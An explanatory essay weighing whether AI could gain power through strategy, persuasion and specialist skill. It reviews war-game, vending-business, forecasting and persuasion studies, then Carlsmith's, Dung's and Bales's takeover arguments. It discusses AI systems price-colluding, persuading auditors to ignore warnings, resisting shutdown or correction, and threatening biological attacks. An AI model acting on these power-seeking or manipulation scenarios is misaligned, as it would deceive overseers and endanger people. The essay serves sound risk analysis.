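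The models clearly reasoned about one another, but the tournament doesn't show how good they were at strategy. They played only against each other, so even the winner could be weak by human standards. The evidence for the most striking reversals comes from a handful of games. Payne also acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

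Winning is also an odd measure of success in a nuclear crisis. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game ran for the full 40 turns, one side slowly lost territory, and neither did more than make nuclear threats. Many real leaders would consider that the best result of the tournament. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The United States helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey, so never making concessions is an important weakness in a strategist.

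Comparisons with people are rarer. Payne summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. These results don't show whether the models or the experts would have done better.

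Other studies suggest that models' choices depend heavily on the set-up. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made one-off choices in geopolitical scenarios and picked the most aggressive option only once in more than 700 decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding that models change their decisions when researchers reword the prompt or run it again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged once the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a real president.

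### Running a small business

*Vending-Bench* (2025) has a language model operate a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Andon Labs, which developed the test, later made a harder version that lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is its average final bank balance over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

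In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy street in San Francisco and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. This is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but that estimate was for a machine without AI rivals, and it doesn't show what an experienced shopkeeper would actually earn.

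Real shops have been harder to run. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had Claude manage a small shop in its office to test whether AI could acquire and manage resources. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes how Claude found suppliers and set prices but failed to make a profit in the first phase, because of its mistakes and the discounts that customers talked it into. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with more than 500 users, and Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives their total sales as just over $14,000, before costs.

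Researchers have since simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, all listed in *AutoVend* (2026). The paper also notes that the final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded. A shop might make money because the agent chose its products well or because the simulated customers were easy to please.

These tests measure whether a system can keep a business going for months, including negotiating with suppliers, which takes some persuasion. They involve few of the decisions owners usually call strategic, such as which business to enter, when to sell it, or how to survive a much larger competitor that is willing to lose money. Failure is therefore more informative than success, because a system that can keep a vending machine profitable may still be very bad at running a conglomerate, whereas one that can't is unlikely to do it well.

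### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems have come closest to the best humans at forecasting. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting site's seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants predicted things like the price of Brent crude and whether an American state would restrict data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

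Entrants to the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many of them answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Winning the Cup is much better evidence of forecasting skill than a high percentile, since the winner has to beat the committed forecasters too.

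Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, which gives the same questions to the best bots and to ten professionals with strong records. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the answers on each side into a team forecast and compares the two. For a yes-or-no question about something that then happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability the bot team gave and p is the probability the professionals gave. A negative score means that the professionals did better. If they gave 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score about −1.26.

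*FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25 over 99 shared questions in early 2026, so the typical gap was about as large as in that example. The average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which is like giving 65% when the professionals gave 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest average at −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

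The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best long-term forecasting records. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that bots that rely on market prices will change their forecasts whenever the market moves, even during a scare that a good human forecaster can ignore. It also says that language models haven't equalled the superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

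A system could get a perfect score in these tournaments and still lack much of what strategy requires. The organisers choose the questions, and the forecasters don't have to act on the answers. A strategist also needs to compare options, such as what will happen if a company cuts its prices and what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of these forecasts can be checked, because the company can't do both, so the tournaments are a much weaker test of how well a system compares options than of how well it predicts events.

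### Why extra intelligence might not help much

In a 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman dispute the idea that AI could take control of the world by outplanning people. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass humans in many fields and that some systems will be able to pursue long-term strategies, but they doubt that such systems would have much of an advantage as strategists.

Barak and Edelman distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits soon after it is done, such as a computer program or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can judge until they have played out. They expect AI to be far better than people at the first kind of work. But people will have those AI tools too, so the right comparison is between a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a company run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI company to have at most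 a small advantage.

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is too chaotic for long plans. A powerful computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but for a day two months away it does no better than the seasonal average. They think economies and wars are similar. Extra skill and computing power help a great deal with questions of medium difficulty, but beyond some point in the future, nobody can do better than simple rules. A plan with a response ready for every countermove is useful in chess, where the rules limit what can happen, but it is of little use to a company when a war or an invention can upset it.

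Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men who took intelligence tests for the army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly and accurately, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

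They also argue that a system rewarded only at the end of a long plan learns very little if most attempts fail partway through. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the plan, fewer than 1% of attempts will survive 500 steps. A government can't go back to an earlier point in a war and try something else, as a program can in chess.

The Swedish figures are the weakest part of the case. Companies choose leaders for contacts, confidence and experience as well as intelligence, so the average score of those chosen doesn't show how much intelligence would help. The same figures also show that heads of larger companies scored higher than heads of smaller ones. Differences among Swedish men also reveal little about a system that can read every contract a company has signed.

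A reader of the essay objected that scientists also pursue long programmes whose value is unclear for decades, while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. That seems right, but it only changes which work counts as long-term. It doesn't show that the distant future is more predictable than Barak and Edelman think.

### Speed, copies and coordination

AI may win at strategy even if the distant future is unpredictable, because a strategist doesn't have to foresee everything. A company that notices a change in demand within an hour can respond before its rival has met to discuss it. The advantage from each decision may be small, but it accumulates. A company that grows 2% more than its rival every quarter will more than double in size relative to that rival in ten years.

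AI is fast at the research behind decisions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups in the field, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers forecasts in ten minutes for a few dollars.

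An owner can also copy a good AI strategist. An army can use a brilliant general in only one place at a time, but it could assign a copy of a brilliant program to every unit. Developers can also make a system practise in a way that people can't, by wiping a forecasting bot's memory, giving it only the information available before some past event, and checking whether changes to its instructions would have improved its forecast. This partly answers the point about restarting a war, but history records only what followed the decisions people actually made, so replaying it can't show how a different decision would have turned out.

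Copies could also coordinate better than people, who hoard information and compete for promotion, but the evidence is mixed. The models that ran vending machines quickly broke their pricing agreement, and in Payne's tournament two copies of Claude with opposing roles went to nuclear war, ending the game in seven turns. Copies with the same goal might cooperate much better, but they would probably also make the same mistakes at the same time. Larger teams don't automatically do better either. In the summer FutureEval, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

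Barak and Edelman have a good answer to part of this reply, which is that a human chief executive can also have a thousand fast AI advisers. The all-AI company's only advantage is then that it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve its decisions. The value of that probably depends on the business. Having a person approve each trade on a stock exchange would make the company far too slow, but letting someone spend a week considering a merger would do it almost no harm.

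A footnote in their own essay contains evidence against their view. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Such contests seem to have died out after the programs became much stronger, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything. Business is far more chaotic than chess, so the same may not happen in business, but the example shows that an assisted human isn't always better than an unassisted machine.

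The argument from chaos seems strong against plans that depend on predicting events decades ahead. It is a weaker reason to think that better strategists would gain little power, because companies and armies compete with each other, and a strategist who is wrong about most things can still beat a rival who is wrong slightly more often.

### What would settle it

Forecasting contests could test part of the disagreement if they lasted longer. If the argument from chaos is right, the best forecasters' lead should shrink as the questions move from one month ahead to one year and then five, until everyone is relying on the same simple rules. Research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in 2015 found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. Greater skill let them forecast five times further ahead with the same reliability,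 but this doesn't show that still more skill could produce another such gain. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks that people are still better than AI at multi-year questions, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

A direct test would need many similar businesses, such as a chain of several hundred small shops. The chain could randomly assign each shop to a human manager with AI advisers, an AI that needs a person's approval for major decisions, or an AI acting alone, and compare profits after three years. If the AI acting alone did no better than the assisted managers, Barak and Edelman would be right, at least about shops. If it did better, the chain could repeat the trial with the AI slowed to human speed and the shops' systems unable to communicate, so that any remaining advantage would have to come from better judgement.

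Because nobody can run a trial like this with real wars, the nearest substitute is a series of war games in which experienced officers, with and without AI advisers, play against AI systems over months. The organizers would have to decide in advance how to score an officer who gives up territory to avoid a nuclear exchange.

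## Persuasion and manipulation

An AI system with no authority of its own depends on persuading people to carry out its plans. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter.

This definition covers both honest and dishonest methods. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, a paper on medical chatbots, contrasts rational persuasion, which relies on sound reasoning and balanced, relevant facts, with manipulation, which exploits biases in how people think. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. A car dealer who shows a customer accurate running costs is persuading rationally. If he first quotes an absurd price so that the real one seems low, he is manipulating the customer without lying. If he winds back the odometer, he is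 deceiving them.

Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation as one item. That makes sense in a definition based on power, because a politician who wins by manipulation holds the same office as one who wins by honest argument.

### What it means to beat the best persuaders

Researchers could compare AI with the best human persuaders by how far each changes opinions in one conversation, how often each gets people to act, or how many people each reaches. Suppose a canvasser persuades one in ten people over 10,000 conversations in her career, while a chatbot persuades one in a hundred over a million conversations in a week. The canvasser is ten times as persuasive per conversation, but the chatbot persuades 10,000 people in total, compared with her 1,000.

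Measuring persuasion also requires finding out whether people changed their minds. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for judging the risk from its o1 model mainly by how persuasive raters found its messages. People's impressions of which messages are persuasive rarely match the messages' actual effects.

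### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Until recently, AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a review of 121 experiments that found no difference between AI and humans in changing attitudes or behaviour. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots based on Anthropic's models of 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements.

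Newer models persuade people better than experts do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

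AI moved opinions about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

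All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after it. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded AI's average.

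AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims closely tracked the change in opinion.

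An AI that argues about as well as a champion but much faster still outperforms the champion. But the rules of the experiment may have exaggerated the gap. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers. The researchers also didn't test politicians, salespeople, negotiators or face-to-face conversations, so the result doesn't show that AI beats the best human persuaders in general.

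The team questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Getting people to act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new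 decision to donate.

Many of the same researchers had already tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and no human persuaders. Conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

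Of eight methods, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the methods raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't.

The researchers found no correlation between how much a method or model changed people's opinions and how much it changed their behaviour. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a developer who tested only for changes of opinion might overlook a system that was very good at mobilising supporters, which political parties need to do at least as much as they need to win people over.

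### Personal data, model size and accuracy

Personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive in the largest study of the question, although many people worry that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Tailoring the arguments to a participant's views and background added only 0.43 points to the shift in opinion.

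Salvi and colleagues initially appeared to find a much larger effect. Their 900 participants debated either each other or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without them. Put another way, when the two weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

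That doesn't show that the personal details made the difference, which would require comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim in an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data from a short questionnaire therefore probably adds little. These experiments don't show what a company could do with years of someone's private messages, which contain far more information.

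GPT-4's success in the debates is also some evidence against the idea that AI wins by producing more text. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only a sentence or two at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. But its opponents were ordinary participants arguing an assigned side, so they were much easier to beat than champion debaters.

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the 2025 study of 19 models, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. A group without much money could therefore have its own persuasive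 system, even if large companies limit theirs.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, but the accurate share of the newer GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, presumably because a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of true ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped, since another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. David Rand, one of the researchers, likewise said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't "more compelling than truth".

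In the 2026 experiments, participants' judgments about whether their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A model's unintentional errors aren't deception in the usual sense, but they leave listeners just as wrong as deliberate lies would.

It is also hard to say whether persuading people with a large number of facts counts as manipulation. Each extra fact might give people another good reason to agree, or increase the chance that they meet the one argument that matters to them. Or people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, which would be closer to exploiting a bias. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

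### How many votes a conversation is worth

A change in opinion gives a campaign power only if it reaches enough people and lasts until they vote. A rough estimate of the votes gained is

votes = N × c × e × r

where N is the number of adults who see an invitation to talk to a chatbot, c is the share who accept, e is the immediate change in the probability of voting for the candidate, and r is the share of that change left on election day.

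Suppose a campaign advertises its chatbot to all 8 million adults in an American state. Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta's platforms $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages, so c is about 0.9%. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that talking to an AI that favoured Kamala Harris raised the share of participants who said they would vote for her by 2.13 percentage points, which is the value used for e. Vargiu and Nai (2025) found in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect on participants' support for a candidate remained after a month. If the effect on votes fades at the same rate, r is about 1/3.

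The campaign would have about 71,000 conversations. Its gain would be some 1,500 votes immediately and 500 a month later. Even if all 500 came from the rival candidate, the margin would change by only 1,000, which would matter only in an extremely close race. Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada, 5.0 points for one candidate and 7.2 for the other. Using either figure would more than double the result.

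Reaching more people makes a much bigger difference. If half the state's adults already discussed politics with a chatbot, and its owner made it favour one candidate, the same calculation would give about 28,000 votes. The owner would already have an audience, though the chatbot would be no more persuasive per conversation. This assumes that people would respond to a slanted assistant as they did to one in a study, and that nobody would notice the slant.

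Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote won through a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 through video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that chatbots would work as well in real life as in a survey, but that advertisements would have only 1% of their survey effect. The 1% figure was the lowest given by any of the study's 12 experts. The median was 14%, which would cut the cost of a vote won through advertising to about $7.

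### Attention, trust and rival messages

Getting people's attention is therefore a serious obstacle. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research on online persuasion concentrates on how a message affects each person and neglects how many people see it. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments on opinions lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

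Distrust of AI seems to be a weaker obstacle. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and found no significant difference in how persuasive they were. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). But people who strongly distrust AI may be less likely to join such a study.

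Rival messages probably matter more. Participants in most of these experiments heard only one side, while voters also hear from opponents, newspapers and relatives. If both parties use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they decide which positions it will argue for.

### Are people hard to fool?

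In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than is commonly believed. They compare what they hear with what they already think, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. In his view, propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and when they seem to work, the audience was usually already inclined to believe the message.

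Some of the evidence fits this view. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Most of AI's effect on opinions fades within months, and most people who signed the petitions already agreed with them.

Other results fit Mercier's view badly. Participants failed to notice false claims, and 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. A defender of Mercier could reply that participants had little reason to be on guard, because a wrong opinion about a policy had no consequences for them. That seems plausible for a survey, but voters in many elections also have little reason to be on guard, because a single vote almost never decides the result.

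A stronger reply is that an AI system could gain the trust of people who talk to it every day. If people decide whom to trust partly by how good their past advice was, an assistant could earn trust through a year of reliable help with tax forms and medical questions. Its owner could then use that trust to promote a candidate or an investment. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them. None of the experiments described here tested this. The debaters and canvassers were also strangers to their audience, and friends or family doctors might likewise be much more persuasive than strangers.

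Repetition alone might sustain an effect without making it grow indefinitely. In the 2025 study of 19 models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If each monthly conversation moved someone 10 points and 40% of the total shift survived until the next one, the shift would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. A daily assistant might produce a larger shift, but people may tire of hearing the same argument.

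### Officials and generals

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and even those asked to donate had at most a bonus of a few pounds at stake. A general deciding whether to attack has intelligence reports, advisers who disagree, and a career and many lives at stake. There is slight evidence that such people would be harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect on topics where opinions were strong, though they had too few participants to rule one out.

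A modest change of opinion may also not change a decision. If a general's support for an attack rises from 20 to 33 on a scale of 100, the attack still doesn't happen. A change of the same size could reverse the decision of someone who was almost evenly divided.

Officials may be much easier to reach than voters. If a ministry uses an AI system to summarise reports, officials read its output every morning, and the system can influence their decisions through what it leaves out, without winning an argument or saying anything false. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Such a system might gain far more from persuading one auditor to ignore a warning than a campaign gains from winning thousands of votes.

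## Does breadth make a system dangerous?

An AI system that could talk any auditor into ignoring a warning would be dangerous even if it knew no chemistry and couldn't write code. So it isn't obvious that breadth is what makes AI a threat, although many of the best-known warnings are about AGI. The answer may also depend on whether the harm comes from misuse, where the system helps a person with a harmful aim, or from loss of control, where the system pursues something its developers didn't intend and they can't stop it.

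Carlsmith wrote his list of power-granting tasks for an argument about loss of control. A short version goes like this:

1. Research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion give power to whoever does them well enough.
2. An AI system that outdoes the best humans at some of these tasks could gain a great deal of power if it tried.
3. A system that makes plans, and understands what power would let it do, may have a reason to try.
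4. Such systems therefore deserve concern, whether or not anyone would call them AGI.

Some people want power and will harm others to get it. That is enough to make misuse a concern, even if the claim about the system's own reasons is false.

Breadth matters mainly to the claim that a system could gain power by outdoing people at "some" of the tasks. If one task is enough, a specialist can be dangerous, and the some-domain test correctly identifies the dangerous systems. If a system must outdo people at nearly all of the tasks, the every-domain test is more accurate.

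A system can deserve concern without being likely to take over. Carlsmith first estimated about a 5% chance that an existential catastrophe of this kind would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had given a 65% chance that suitable systems would be feasible by 2070, so his original estimate implies about an 8% chance that the rest of the argument holds if they are.

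### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith adds two conditions to advanced capability. The first, agentic planning, means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, as a person does when they work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cut it down. The second, strategic awareness, means that these models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power, and that the system uses them when it plans. He calls a system with all three properties an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

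A thermostat doesn't plan, because it has no model of where its actions lead. A forest fire doesn't plan either, however effectively it spreads. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans by using a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. But it has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith classifies self-driving cars the same way, though he says he hasn't looked into them closely.

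One test of strategic awareness is whether a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this kind of knowledge to choose its own actions. A language model might explain very well why a company shouldn't depend on a single bank, yet never use such knowledge in its own choices. Similarly, a model may write a business plan on request without planning to do anything itself.

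In 2021 Carlsmith couldn't tell whether language models such as GPT-3 planned at all. He counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well enough. By that standard, the models that played Payne's war games probably qualify, since they predicted their opponents' moves and chose actions accordingly, even though the games were set in an invented world.

A system can meet these conditions even if it has no lasting ambitions and plans only when someone gives it a task. It doesn't need a robot body or a bank account. Even a system that can only answer questions may plan how to answer them.

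Several programs can also qualify together even if none does alone. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with one program that predicts earnings, another that proposes plans, a third that predicts whether human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the four programs pursue higher earnings within the law, though no single one does.

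### Could such a system gain power?

Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, by which he means that people would have as little say over their future as chimpanzees now have over theirs. His "powerful AI" has to surpass humans in only some domains that grant power.

Part of his case is that AI has advantages no human can match. Signals travel much faster in computers than in nerves, and AI systems don't get tired and can coordinate almost instantly. Because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies straight away. Those copies might then do AI research and build more capable successors. People may also give AI access voluntarily. They have already connected language models to the internet, and some want to give AI access to military equipment.

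Speed and numbers multiply the abilities a system already has, but only self-improvement could add a missing one. A million copies of a chess program would still only play chess. A million tireless copies of the world's best hacker would be formidable, so speed and numbers make a strong specialist more dangerous without making it broader.

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as Magnus Carlsen would beat an ordinary chess player whenever he wanted to. Dung needs this strong sense of "capable" because he wants to show that disempowerment will happen. But this definition makes the premise hard to defend, since being better than every scientist at science falls far short of guaranteeing victory over every government and army.

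Systems can warrant concern even if they are far from "capable" in Dung's sense. If 100 such systems each made one attempt, with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would learn from the early failures, but other AI systems might learn from them too.

Dung also compares AI with humans, who came to dominate other mammals through superior mental abilities. This comparison fits broad superiority much better than a single outstanding skill, because humans combined planning, language, toolmaking and cooperation, and passed on what they learned. His general principle refers to beings that are superior in "sufficiently many important domains", which is closer to the every-domain test than his definition of powerful AI suggests. Dung can reply that his claim is about many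 kinds of powerful AI, not all of them, but then the comparison doesn't help to show that a specialist AI could dominate humans.

Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

### Institutions, resources and rivals

The main objection to the claim about gaining power is that power depends on much more than skill. An AI system holds no office, so it would have to act through people who do, or build up its own resources.

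Carlsmith accepts much of this. A system that outperforms the best individuals won't necessarily outperform the best organisations, especially once those organisations have AI of their own. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and months of experiments, and factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, so activity on that scale is hard to hide.

Rivals with AI can defend against some threats better than others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider an AI system that secretly prepares a contagious, deadly virus and then releases it. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. That could take months or years, during which many people could die and the attacker could release something else.

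Such an attack would still not leave the AI securely in power. Bengio and colleagues expect an AI to depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as skilled and as common as people. If it killed the people it depended on before then, it would soon stop working. It might gain more by threatening an attack, if people believed the threat and couldn't find the computers it ran on.

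The objection is therefore more convincing about lasting control than about catastrophe. A specialist system may be able to do enormous damage with one ability, but it would need many abilities or many helpers to govern anything afterwards.

### Would it try?

Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is the hypothesis of instrumental convergence. If a system plans strategically in pursuit of an objective its designers didn't intend, it will usually have an incentive to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. Following Bostrom, he says such a system might, for example, want to stay in operation, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own abilities, develop technology and acquire resources.

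He illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. OpenAI had rewarded them only for hiding and finding, and they took control of the objects because it helped them win. But the game was simple, and nobody was trying to discourage the players from taking objects. It also isn't clear how much they planned.

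An AI system can also go wrong without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electricity grid and supplies only one of two towns during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives. That could be very harmful, but engineers can correct it once they notice. Correcting it would be much harder if the system also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or blocked the engineers from changing its settings.

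Critics point out that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to gain power. Most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, advanced capability makes a system more likely to try to gain power, as well as more likely to succeed, because a very able system has more easy ways to gain it.

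Developers might also train AI systems never to consider such plans, much as most people never consider murder. Carlsmith thinks this is possible and would be very good news. But such a system would have to keep failing to consider plans that it fully understood and that would serve its objectives. He thinks this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. It seems reasonable to conclude that an APS system with flawed objectives may have a reason to seek power, without concluding how often it would act on that reason.

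### What people would lose

Even if an AI seeks power and gets it, people might be no worse off. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do much more, but patients gain too. Carlsmith's definition of power covers only the power to do things. Concluding that people will lose power just because AI will gain it confuses the two kinds.

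Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems might dominate people, using power over them illegitimately. People might lose the ability to build good lives from day to day. Or humanity might lose its influence over the direction of civilisation, even if individuals remained comfortable. AI systems could cause any of these losses by seeking control over people or by taking land, money or energy that people need.

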